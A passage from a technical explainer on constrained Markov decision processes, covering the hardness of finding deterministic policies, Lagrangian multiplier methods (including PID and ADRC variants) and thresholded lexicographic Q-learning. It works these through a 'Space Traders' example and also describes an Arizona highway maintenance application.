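The problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Such an algorithm would also solve a large family of other hard problems in polynomial time. Szepesvári's post gives a short proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy meets all the floors. The proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic hard problem that asks whether a network of one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

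The road network becomes a decision problem when each town is a state and each road out of it is an action. The agent starts in a chosen home town and earns 1 each time it leaves home, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 1/2. A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a given town, so either the agent never comes home and its return is 1, or it comes home every m steps and its return is 1 / (1 − (1/2)ᵐ).

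With four towns, a full round trip gives a return of 16/15, or about 1.067. A loop through only three towns gives 8/7, or about 1.143, and shorter loops give more. A floor on the reward and a floor on the same reward with its sign reversed can together require a return of exactly 16/15. The first floor excludes policies that never come home, and the second acts as an upper limit that excludes loops that skip a town. A deterministic policy meets both floors only if it drives the full round trip, so anyone who can test whether such a policy exists can also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

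This argument doesn't apply to randomised policies, because they can reach 16/15 on average by mixing short loops with trips that never return. For them, checking feasibility means checking whether the flow equations and the floors have a common solution, which is a linear program. This requires a common discount factor. Szepesvári cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that feasibility becomes NP-hard again when there are many constraints, each with a different discount factor.

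The difficulty also depends on the number of floors. With a single floor, testing feasibility is easy even for deterministic policies, because one can maximise that objective alone and check whether the result reaches the floor. But according to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025), finding the best feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard with one floor, and finding any feasible one is NP-hard with two. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* also used round trips to prove that finding the best feasible deterministic policy is hard. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) showed that deciding whether a deterministic policy without memory can achieve a given list of returns is NP-complete, even with two objectives.

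These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are manageable. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, turned the search into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Solvers can take very long on large problems but return an exact answer.

The other option is approximation. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for problems with one constraint on an expected cost. The algorithm finds a deterministic policy that respects the constraint and comes as close to the best return as the designer likes. Whether this was possible had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

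For a fixed number of constraints greater than one, McMahan's 2025 paper gives a weaker guarantee. Its policy earns at least as much as the best feasible deterministic policy but may exceed each cost limit by a small amount ε, and so may fall slightly short of a required minimum. A designer can compensate by tightening every limit by ε beforehand, provided that some policy still meets the tighter limits.

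### Justifying a random choice

The objection to randomised policies is that they are hard to justify to the people they affect. In a 2024 paper, McMahan gives the example of passengers in a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Szepesvári adds that random decisions are hard to reproduce, although a carefully controlled pseudorandom generator would let an auditor replay them.

In Space Traders the objection has some force. The optimal policy meets the floor on average over the draw, but a crew that draws the teleport has a success probability of 0.85, below the floor, while a crew that draws the indirect route is certain to return. Under DI every crew departs with the same success probability of 0.9, which is above the floor, but each trip takes 3.3 units of time longer. Whether the extra time is worth it depends on what the floor was for. The draw does no harm if the floor protects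 the company's average deliveries, but if it is a promise to each crew, the randomised policy breaks that promise four times out of five.

The dilemma does not arise in some problems with continuous states, because deterministic policies can achieve every list of returns that randomised ones can. This holds if neither the distribution of starting states nor any transition puts positive probability on a single exact state. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) rely on this known result in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*. They consider the condition mild for physical systems, which usually contain continuous noise.

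Intuitively, noise in the state can replace random choice by the agent. If the state included a continuous measurement of the solar wind, the agent could teleport on the calmest 80% of days and take the indirect route on the rest. An operator can write this rule down, and its decisions are reproducible. The rule is easy to defend if teleporting is safer on calm days. If the wind has no effect on the teleport, the crew's route is still decided by chance.

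### Road maintenance in Arizona

Arizona's highway department was using this approach by 1980. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a system that produced maintenance policies for each mile of the state's 7,400-mile highway network. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a later paper on the same system, a Markov process models how traffic and weather wear the pavement down and how much each level of funding can improve it. A linear program then minimises the total cost of keeping the network at specified standards, which serve as the floors.

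Golabi and colleagues report that the system saved $14 million in its first year, fiscal 1980–81, which was almost a third of the state's budget for preserving its roads. They forecast savings of $101 million over the following four years. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't separate the effect of the floors from the effect of better pavement predictions.

A road network also makes randomisation much easier to accept. If the solution is to resurface roads in a certain condition with probability 0.2, the department can resurface a fifth of the miles in that condition without drawing at random. Engineers can choose which fifth based on factors the model leaves out, such as which stretches are near a crew already at work.

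## Lagrangian methods: finding the right weight by learning

The linear program for a CMDP needs every transition probability and has one unknown for each pair of state and action. A learning agent doesn't have those probabilities, and a robot that steers by camera has far too many states to list. The most common learning methods therefore return to the weighted sum, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise, and adjust the weight during training. They raise the weight when the agent's performance is below the floor and lower it when performance is above.

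### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The Lagrangian adds each floor's weighted surplus to the main objective:

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + λ₁(V₁(π) − θ₁) + … + λₙ(Vₙ(π) − θₙ)

The weights λ₁, …, λₙ are the Lagrange multipliers, and none of them may be negative. Once they are fixed, the floors contribute only a constant, so maximising L means maximising an ordinary weighted sum. The dual function is the highest value that any policy reaches at the given multipliers:

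d(λ) = max L(π, λ) over all policies π

No feasible policy can have a V₀ above d(λ). A feasible policy's surpluses are all zero or more, so its L is at least its V₀, and d(λ) is at least as high as any policy's L. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this upper bound as low as possible. Paternain and colleagues point out that the problem has only one unknown per floor and is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck short of the minimum.

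In Space Traders with the success floor, V₀ is minus the expected time, and

L = −time + λ × (success − 0.88)

An upper bound on minus the time is a lower bound on the time itself.

| λ | Best policy | d(λ) | Lower bound on expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TT | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | TT | −7.875 | 7.875 |
| 80 | TI | −10.9 | 10.9 |
| 90 | TI and II tie | −11.2 | 11.2 |
| 100 | II | −10 | 10 |
| 150 | II | −4 | 4 |

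The strongest bound is 11.2 units, at λ = 90. This equals the exact minimum from the linear program, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the best bound and the true optimum, is zero.

### Why the gap is zero

Paternain and colleagues proved that a CMDP has no duality gap if its rewards are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds every floor (Slater's condition). The result isn't obvious, because expected returns are not concave in a policy's action probabilities, and non-concave problems usually have a gap.

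The proof first shows that the best achievable V₀ is a concave function of the floors. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two sets of floors, some policy has the resulting measure, and each of its returns is the average of the two original returns. This policy therefore meets the averaged floors, so the best V₀ at those floors is at least the average of the two original values. Given this concavity, a standard theorem of convex analysis implies that the duality gap is zero.

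The minimum time in Space Traders is 8.5 for a success floor of 0.85 and 22 for a floor of 1. Since 0.88 = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 1, the minimum time for a floor of 0.88 is at most 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 22 = 11.2. The averaged policy usually has to randomise, so the theorem fails if only deterministic policies are allowed. The best deterministic policy that meets the 0.88 floor is DI, which takes 14.5 units, but the best bound is still 11.2, which is 3.3 lower.

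Slater's condition holds in Space Traders because II exceeds the floor by 0.12. If the floor were 1, no policy could exceed it. The duality gap would still be zero, since finite problems are linear programs, but every multiplier of 90 or more would be optimal. A learned multiplier could only rise, because each lost ship would push it up and no surplus could bring it down.

If some policy exceeds the floor by a margin ξ, the optimal multiplier is at most the difference in V₀ between the best feasible policy and that safer policy, divided by ξ. Ding and colleagues use this bound in their work on constrained MDPs. With II as the safer policy, the bound is (22 − 11.2) / 0.12 = 90, which equals the optimal multiplier in this case.

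The theorem assumes that the agent can represent any policy. Paternain and colleagues also considered neural networks, which can only approximate most policies. If the network's action probabilities in each state differ from the desired ones by at most ε in total, its occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1, is off by at most ε / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an ε of 0.001 could shift the measure by up to 0.1. A flexible enough network makes the loss from approximation as small as the designer likes.

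### The tie at the critical multiplier

Even with no duality gap, a designer can't reliably find the right policy by learning the multiplier 90, fixing it and solving an ordinary problem with one reward. At that weight, TI and II both score 68, and so does every mixture of them.

| Share of runs with II (the rest TI) | Success | Expected time | 90 × success − time | Score with a shortfall penalty of 100 |
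|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 68 | −11.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.865 | 9.85 | 68 | −11.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 11.2 | 68 | −11.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.925 | 15.25 | 68 | −15.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 22 | 68 | −22 |

Only the mixture with a share of 0.2 solves the constrained problem, because smaller shares fall below the floor and larger ones take longer than necessary. A standard algorithm that maximises the weighted sum will usually return one of the two deterministic policies, either TI, which falls below the floor, or II, which takes almost twice as long as necessary.

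Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that every optimal policy of a CMDP maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. The converse fails whenever policies that are not optimal also maximise it. If only one policy maximises it, the designer can find the optimal policy by fixing the multipliers at their optimal values and maximising the Lagrangian. If an optimal policy has to randomise, more than one policy always maximises the Lagrangian at those values.

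*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains the difficulty with a game of rock-paper-scissors between Alice and Bob. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so she might as well play rock every time. But then Bob could switch to paper and win. Playing each move a third of the time is Alice's only strategy that Bob can't exploit.

In a CMDP, the imagined opponent chooses λ to make L as low as possible. If the agent flies TI, the opponent can keep raising λ, lowering L by 0.03 per unit without limit. If the agent flies II, the opponent sets λ to zero and L is −22. If the agent mixes the two with a share of 0.2 for II, the surplus is zero and L is −11.2 for any λ. So the agent needs a policy that is best at λ = 90 and for which the opponent cannot lower L by changing λ.

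### Penalising the shortfall of the average

A different score picks out the right mixture. It charges the agent for the amount by which its average success falls short of the floor and gives it nothing for a surplus:

score = −time − c × max(0, 0.88 − success)

The last column of the table shows this score for c = 100, which now has a unique optimum at the floor. Up to the floor, each extra percentage point of success takes at most 0.9 units of time and reduces the penalty by 1 unit. Beyond the floor, it still takes 0.9 units of time but no longer reduces the penalty.

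Any penalty c above 90 gives the same policy, so the designer can set it very high without making the agent too cautious. A very high penalty is also more likely to keep working if the environment changes. For example, if the indirect route out slows from 12 units to 20, the critical value rises from 90 to 120, so a penalty of 100 becomes too low but 1,000 still works.

The drawback is that this score isn't the expected total of any reward the agent could collect step by step, because the penalty depends on the average over all runs. Suppose a programmer instead penalizes each run for its own shortfall. A ship that returns has no shortfall, while a lost ship falls short by the full 0.88, so the expected penalty is 0.88c × (1 − success). This makes the score a weighted sum again, with a weight of 0.88c on success. The agent flies TI at c = 100, where the weight is 88, and II at c = 200, where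 the weight is 176.

### Adjusting the multiplier round by round

The usual method keeps the weighted sum and changes the multiplier after each round of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ − η × (measured return − floor))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The surplus of the current best policy is the slope of the dual function, so the rule moves the multiplier downhill on that function, towards the lowest bound.

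Suppose in each round of Space Traders the agent follows the best policy for the current λ and measures its success probability exactly. With η = 100 and λ starting at zero, the first eleven rounds go as follows.

| Round | λ | Policy | Success | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | TT | 0.7225 | +15.75 |
| 2 | 15.75 | TT | 0.7225 | +15.75 |
| 3 | 31.5 | TT | 0.7225 | +15.75 |
| 4 | 47.25 | TT | 0.7225 | +15.75 |
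| 5 | 63 | TT | 0.7225 | +15.75 |
| 6 | 78.75 | TI | 0.85 | +3 |
| 7 | 81.75 | TI | 0.85 | +3 |
| 8 | 84.75 | TI | 0.85 | +3 |
| 9 | 87.75 | TI | 0.85 | +3 |
| 10 | 90.75 | II | 1.00 | −12 |
| 11 | 78.75 | TI | 0.85 | +3 |

From round 6 on, the same five rounds repeat, four with TI and one with II. Over each cycle the agent succeeds with probability 0.88 and takes 11.2 units on average, which is exactly the constrained optimum. But neither policy it uses is optimal, and λ never settles at 90. Someone who stopped training would most likely be left with TI, which does not meet the floor.

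Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that the average meets the threshold because the multiplier accumulates past shortfalls. At round 6, λ is 78.75, and the shortfalls of the first five rounds add up to 78.75 / 100 = 0.7875. The total shortfall cannot exceed λ / η, so as long as λ stays bounded, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

A large step size makes the average worse. With η = 1,000, in most rounds λ jumps past the range where TI is best, and the agent settles into a six-round cycle with two rounds of TT, one of TI and three of II. Its average success is 0.8825, which meets the floor, but its average time is 12.4 units instead of 11.2.

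### What a changing reward can do

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, placed the multiplier method in a larger family. In a convex MDP, the goal is to find the policy whose occupancy measure minimises a convex function. CMDPs are one example, and Space Traders with the shortfall penalty is another. So is learning to imitate an expert, where the function measures the distance from the expert's occupancy measure.

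They proved that for some of these problems no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies, because no deterministic policy is optimal. Their example is visiting all states and actions as evenly as possible. In Space Traders with the shortfall penalty, the only optimal policy randomises at A, so no fixed reward can make it the only optimal policy either.

A changing reward avoids this problem. Zahavy and colleagues describe a game in which one player sets the reward for each round and the agent responds with a policy. Each player's regret is how much worse it did than the best single choice in hindsight. If both players' average regret goes to zero, the average of the agent's occupancy measures converges to a solution of the convex problem. For suitable algorithms, the error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

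How the reward changes also matters. One rule sets each round's reward from the slope of the penalty at the average result so far. With a shortfall penalty of 100, a successful trip earns 100 while the running average is below 0.88 and nothing while it is above. The agent switches between II and TT, and its average settles at 0.88 success and 12.5 units of time, though 11.2 would be enough. The rule fails because the penalty's slope jumps at the floor. For constrained problems, Zahavy and colleagues list a player that changes the reward in small steps. The multiplier update also does this. In the example with η = 100, it kept the weight near 90, where the agent switches between TI and II.

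The agent doesn't have to solve each round's problem completely. Zahavy and colleagues found that an agent making one learning update per round needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the optimum, compared with 1/ε³ for one that nearly solves every round. Both counts assume that the player setting the reward is given the agent's occupancy measure, which in practice it has to estimate from more samples.

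### Averaging the policies

One way to get a usable policy from the sequence is to store the policies from all rounds and draw one at random before each run. The expected returns of this randomized policy are the averages over the rounds, so any guarantee on those averages also applies to it.

The agent must draw one policy at random and keep it for the whole run. Suppose half the rounds used TT and half used II. One coin toss before departure gives a success probability of 0.861 and an expected time of 11 units. A separate toss at each planet gives 0.856 and 10.6, because the agent sometimes takes one policy's outbound route and the other's return route. A single policy with randomized actions can match the averages from the single toss if its action probabilities are computed by averaging the two policies' occupancy measures, then dividing the result for each state-action pair by the total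 for that state.

Neither approach suits large neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't average their policies, and that storing every network from a long training run is impractical.

### Carrying the multiplier as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating the multiplier λ after training ends. Their agent receives λ as an input alongside the state of the environment. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and the agent learns the best response to each, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one reward. When the agent is deployed, the update rule continues to adjust λ, and the agent acts on the current value.

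Their theorem needs some policy that strictly exceeds every floor, rewards that differ from their floors by at most some number B, and unbiased measurements of each return. Then, for an agent that always plays a best response to the current multipliers, the long-run averages satisfy

- average reward on objective i ≥ θᵢ with probability 1, for every floor;
- expected average reward on the main objective ≥ optimum − ηB²/2.

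The first line is stronger than a floor on the expected return because it applies to almost every individual sequence of actions, if the sequence is long enough. The second line states the drawback of a large step size.

The same argument applies to a company that updates λ after each ship it sends out. A single outcome is 1 or 0, so it differs from the floor by at most 0.88. With η = 1, the average time is within 0.88² / 2 = 0.39 units of the optimum. But with such small steps, λ rises slowly. If it starts at zero, the company flies TT for about 420 trips and TI for about 780 more before λ first reaches 90, and all 1,200 trips are below the floor. Starting λ at 150 avoids this but makes some trips unnecessarily slow.

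With λ as an input, each decision follows a fixed rule, so an auditor can reproduce it without knowing any random draws. The crews' risks still differ, because the company sends a ship by teleport when it has lost few ships recently and by the safe route when it has lost too many.

In a larger version of the monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues required a robot to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. After a million training iterations, they ran the agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four floors. The experiment had no other objective to maximise, so it tested only the first half of the theorem.

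They also compared their method with one that keeps learning a single policy as the multiplier changes. On the smaller monitoring problem, the multiplier crossed its critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The agent had to relearn the right response each time, and the shortfall kept growing while it did. An agent that has already learned a response to every value of the multiplier switches immediately.

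### Methods whose last policy is good

Whether training ends with one fixed policy that meets the floor depends partly on whether the policy or the multiplier changes more slowly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a simulation with one state and two actions, where the agent must take a costly action at least half the time. When the policy changed slowly and the multiplier quickly, the policy converged to taking the costly action half the time. With the speeds reversed, the multiplier converged, but the policy kept swinging between never and always taking that action. If the multiplier barely changes, the policy can become a full best response to it, which is deterministic.

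According to the post, nearly all papers on two-speed learning in CMDPs use the second arrangement, and the post's own arrangement lacks a complete analysis. Even with that arrangement, the simulation converged slowly and with large swings.

Ding and colleagues proved convergence for two methods in which both variables move at the same speed. The first puts a small penalty on the size of the multiplier and adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, which breaks the tie. If the bonus in Space Traders is 0.1 times the entropy, a standard measure of randomness, the best share of II rises smoothly from 5% at λ = 88 to 50% at λ = 90 and 95% at λ = 92. When λ is about 89.1, the best policy has exactly the 20% share that the floor requires, and no other policy ties with it.

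The two additions shift the solution slightly, so an accurate answer needs small additions and small steps. The number of iterations needed to come within ε of both the optimum and the floor grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes at least 64 times as many.

The second method leaves the objective unchanged. At each iteration, it moves both variables a trial step using the previous slopes, then returns to the original point and takes the real step using the slopes at the trial point. It reaches an error of ε in a number of iterations proportional to log²(1/ε), which grows far more slowly, although the constant depends on the problem and could be large. The proof assumes that all optimal policies have the same state visit frequencies and that runs can start in any state. Space Traders violates the second assumption because every run starts at A.

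In a small experiment, Ding and colleagues compared their two methods with a standard multiplier method. The standard method's last policy violated the constraint because the method oscillated. Both new methods met the constraint. The second earned the highest reward of all the methods, and the first earned slightly less.

### Oscillation and overshoot

To see why the swings occur, let x be the share of runs in which the agent flies II instead of TI, and suppose it adjusts x gradually. Then x rises while λ is above 90, and λ rises while x is below 0.2. When x reaches 0.2, λ is at its highest, so x keeps rising past 0.2. λ then falls, but x only turns back once λ drops below 90. The two variables circle the solution without settling on it, and with steps of a fixed size the circles slowly widen.

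Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a controller that relies on a running total alone reacts late. They added two terms to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × running total + K_D × latest increase in cost)

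The first term responds to the violation right away. In the Space Traders example, it lowers λ as soon as x passes 0.2, which acts like friction on the pendulum. The last term responds to a rising cost, even one still below the limit, and is zero when the cost falls. PID controllers, named for these proportional, integral and derivative terms, are among the most widely used in industry.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals past hazards that add to a cost. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. With the plain multiplier method, the cost oscillated or overshot its limit in most of the tasks.

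Raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and eventually removed them, but at high K_I the robots earned less reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes and disrupted learning. With a moderate K_I and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady. The proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of K_I on the four tasks compared. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on a hard task with the four-legged robot.

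The right multiplier also depends on the units. Counting time in Space Traders in tenths of a unit would raise the critical multiplier from 90 to 900, and a step size tuned for the old scale would be ten times too small. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost's influence on each update to match that of the reward. Training then went almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

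But a steady multiplier doesn't guarantee a good policy. In a small experiment by Ding and colleagues, the PID method barely oscillated but ended with a reward far below the optimum.

An older remedy, which Stooke and colleagues trace to 1969, adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian:

L − (c/2) × (success − 0.88)²

Augmented Lagrangian methods use this idea. At λ = 90, the squared term breaks the tie for any positive c, because only the right mixture has no penalty. The term also helps correct a wrong multiplier quickly. With λ = 80 and c = 1,000, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.87, a shortfall of 0.01. Adding c times the shortfall to λ gives 80 + 10 = 90, the right multiplier, after one update. But like the shortfall penalty, the squared term depends on an average over runs, so it can't be given as a fixed reward at each step.

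### Correcting for disturbances

PID control has three settings to tune, and good values for one task may work badly on another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multiplier update based on active disturbance rejection control, an engineering method that estimates unknown influences on a system and counteracts them.

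Their update has two new parts. The first is a temporary target for the cost, which starts at the agent's current level and moves smoothly to the limit. With a cost that starts steady at 100, a limit of 25 and a speed setting of 0.1, the target is about 80 after 10 units of training time, 55 after 20 and 28 after 50. The multiplier therefore doesn't rise sharply at the start of training, when most policies are far from safe.

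The second part is an observer, a small calculation that runs alongside training. It estimates the effect of everything other than the multiplier that changes the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, and the update compensates for this estimate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the PID rule is a special case of their rule, and that the observer estimates disturbances more accurately than integral control if it reacts fast enough.

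On the OmniSafe benchmarks, the method reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and average costs by up to 67%, with competitive rewards. These are the largest reductions reported, so a typical task may improve less.

Two features limit the method's guarantees. The temporary target deliberately allows violations early in training, which is harmless in a simulator but could be unacceptable on a real machine. Zhang and colleagues offer a formula for how fast the observer must react as a way to avoid trial and error, but it requires bounds on how strongly the disturbances vary, and the designer usually has to guess these.

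### Violations that cancel out

A method can meet a floor on average while violating it in most rounds. In the five-round cycle with η = 100, the agent falls short by 0.03 four times and exceeds the floor by 0.12 once. These amounts cancel, so a measure that offsets shortfalls with surpluses shows no violation. If only shortfalls count, the average shortfall is 0.024 per round, and longer training does not reduce it.

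Many theoretical guarantees for CMDPs use the first measure. Ding and colleagues object that such averages hide oscillation, which matters in safety-critical systems. Stooke and colleagues used the second measure in their experiments, adding up only the violations, so a robot couldn't make up for a dangerous period with an overly cautious one.

Cancellation is a problem when a round can do harm that later caution doesn't undo. For these cases, Ding and colleagues tighten the constraint slightly during training. They prove that with a suitable margin, both of their methods eventually produce policies that fully meet the original floor and are within ε of the best return. Policies from earlier in training have no such guarantee.

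### The cost of allowing no violation

A strict floor takes more data than one the agent may miss slightly. By a rough calculation, measuring a success rate near 0.88 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 4,000 runs. A designer who tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 can aim for 0.88 and stop there.

A designer who tolerates no shortfall has to aim for 0.89 instead. At the critical multiplier of 90, the extra percentage point adds 0.9 units of time. To add no more than 0.1 units, the margin can be at most 0.1 / 90, or about 0.0011. Measuring success that precisely takes about 330,000 runs, 81 times as many as a margin of one percentage point requires. Even then the confidence is only 95%, and no finite number of runs gives certainty.

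In general, a margin of δ reduces the main objective by about λ*δ, where λ* is the optimal multiplier. To keep this loss below ε, the margin can be at most ε / λ*, and the number of runs grows with the square of λ* / ε. Since λ* can be as large as a constant divided by ξ, the amount by which the safest known policy exceeds the floor, the number of runs can grow as 1 / (ε²ξ²). Strict compliance therefore requires the most runs when even the safest known policy barely exceeds the floor and a small margin gives up a lot of performance.

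## Thresholded lexicographic ordering: floors in order of priority

A thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) puts the floors in order of priority, whereas a constrained Markov decision process gives them all the same priority. A TLO can rank any two policies, including two that both miss a floor. The designer chooses the order and sets a threshold for every objective except the last.

The ordering works on whole lists of expected returns. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that comes down to two steps. The first is to clip each return that has a threshold:

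cᵢ(π) = min(Vᵢ(π), θᵢ) for i = 1, …, n

The second is to compare the lists (c₁, …, cₙ, V₀) in dictionary order, so the first entry where two policies differ determines which is better. V₀ is the last objective and has no threshold, so more of it is always better.

In Space Traders, with success first and a threshold of 0.88, the nine policies rank as follows.

| Rank | Policy | Success | Success clipped at 0.88 | Expected time |
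|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DI | 0.90 | 0.88 | 14.5 |
| 2 | ID | 0.90 | 0.88 | 19.9 |
| 3 | II | 1.00 | 0.88 | 22 |
| 4 | TI | 0.85 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 5 | IT | 0.85 | 0.85 | 12 |
| 6 | DD | 0.81 | 0.81 | 12.61 |
| 7 | DT | 0.765 | 0.765 | 5.5 |
| 8 | TD | 0.765 | 0.765 | 6.715 |
| 9 | TT | 0.7225 | 0.7225 | 0 |

Clipping removes II's advantage in reliability, so it ranks third because it is slow. Below the threshold, time only breaks ties, so TT comes last even though it is instantaneous. Skalse and Abate proved that no weighted sum can reproduce this ranking outside trivial cases.

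### Agreement with the constrained problem

If some policy meets every floor, TLO and the constrained problem select the same policies. The clipped returns of a feasible policy are exactly θ₁, …, θₙ, the highest values that clipping allows. A policy that misses a floor has at least one lower clipped return, so it ranks below every feasible policy. Feasible policies tie on all the clipped returns, so TLO ranks them by V₀ alone and selects those that maximise V₀ subject to the floors.

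The order of priority doesn't affect this argument because, as Tercan and Prabhu point out, it matters only when the agent can't meet all the floors together. In Space Traders, TLO selects DI if the agent is limited to deterministic policies, and the mixture with an expected time of 11.2 if the agent may randomise.

All of this assumes comparing complete policies, but there are usually far too many to list. The best-known learning algorithm for TLO instead applies the thresholds to individual actions, which can produce a different policy.

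### Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard method for problems with one reward. The agent keeps a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. Like backward induction, the method relies on the Bellman optimality equation.

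Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to objectives with a fixed ordering. They gave conditions under which the Bellman equation still holds, for a special class of problems in which each objective can be evaluated separately. They wrote that the approach is most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and a further criterion should choose among them. This use is closer to breaking ties than to giving up performance above a floor.

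In thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the agent stores one table of Q-values per objective. It chooses an action in state s by filtering:

1. Start with all the actions available in s.
2. Keep the actions whose Q-value on objective 1 reaches θ₁. If there are none, keep only those with the highest value.
3. Filter the remaining actions in the same way for objective 2, and so on down the order.
4. From whatever is left, take the action with the highest Q-value on the last objective.

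*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that follow norms, gives nearly the same procedure and concedes that the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

The original update clips the Q-values as well:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← min(θᵢ, rᵢ(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Qᵢ(s′, a′))

The maximum covers only the actions a′ that the higher-priority objectives allow in s′. A learning agent uses the next state it observes instead of the sum.

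*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) adapted the method to neural networks and identified several problems with the clipping. One is that clipping before averaging gives too low a value. If an action leads with equal probability to states worth 1 and 0.8, its value is 0.9, which meets a threshold of 0.88. But the update clips the 1 to 0.88 before averaging it with 0.8, and the result, 0.84, wrongly falls below the threshold.

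Learning from samples makes this worse. The direct route back to A succeeds nine times in ten, but if the agent clips each outcome at 0.88, the average is only 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792.

Errors in the network add to the problem. Suppose a collision earns −1, the threshold is −0.1 and γ is 0.99. Underestimating the next state's value by just over 0.001 is then enough to make a safe action appear to miss the threshold.

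Li and Czarnecki therefore store unclipped Q-values and relax the comparison only when the agent chooses an action. Their filter keeps every action whose Q-value is within a fixed slack of the best one in the current state. The agent learned to drive on multilane roads and through intersections, and the same policy worked on a ring road without further training. Since each objective only has to supply a set of acceptable actions, a designer can replace a learned objective with a hand-written rule.

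Neither version guarantees that the agent meets a given floor. Li and Czarnecki warn that the original algorithm can produce arbitrarily bad policies even when some policy exceeds the threshold from every state. They state that under their own version, the total loss on an objective is at most the slack divided by 1 − γ, which is a hundred times the slack when γ = 0.99.

### The wrong policy in Space Traders

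*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* works through the agent's choices in Space Traders with a threshold of 0.88. It starts with the choice at B because the values at A depend on it.

| Choice | Success from there | Expected time from there | Reaches 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, indirect | 1.00 | 10 | Yes |
| B, direct | 0.90 | 7.9 | Yes |
| B, teleport | 0.85 | 0 | No |
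| A, indirect (then direct) | 0.90 | 19.9 | Yes |
| A, direct (then direct) | 0.81 | 12.61 | No |
| A, teleport (then direct) | 0.765 | 6.715 | No |

At B, two routes meet the threshold, and the agent takes the direct one because it is faster. Given that choice, only the indirect route at A meets the threshold. The resulting policy, ID, has a success probability of 0.9 and an expected time of 19.9, although DI dominates it with an expected time of 14.5.

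The version with slack doesn't find DI either. With a slack of 0.12, the agent accepts the direct route at both planets, because each choice, judged separately, lowers the probability of success by only 0.1. It ends up with DD, whose success probability of 0.81 is below the floor. With a slack below 0.1, it accepts only the indirect routes and ends up with II. With a slack of 0.15 or more, it accepts every route and ends up with TT.

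As with backward induction, this happens because the right test at B depends on the route out. A return leg with a success probability of 0.88 is enough after the indirect route out, but after the direct route the probability must be at least 0.88 / 0.9 ≈ 0.978, which only the indirect route back provides.

A common way to handle thresholds on total reward is to let the agent's choice depend on the rewards it has already collected. This doesn't help here, because a ship that reaches B has earned nothing towards success on either route. Ships lost on the way lower the average, but those losses happen in other runs and so don't show up in the rewards this ship has collected.

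The same problem arises when no policy is dominated. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reproduces an example by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati in which an action with a cost of 1 leads to one of two branches, and the floor on success is 0.6.

| Branch | Probability | Plan | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.2 | Careful | 50 | 1.00 |
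| Rare | 0.2 | Cheap | 10 | 0.50 |
| Common | 0.8 | Careful | 30 | 0.75 |
| Common | 0.8 | Give up | 0 | 0 |

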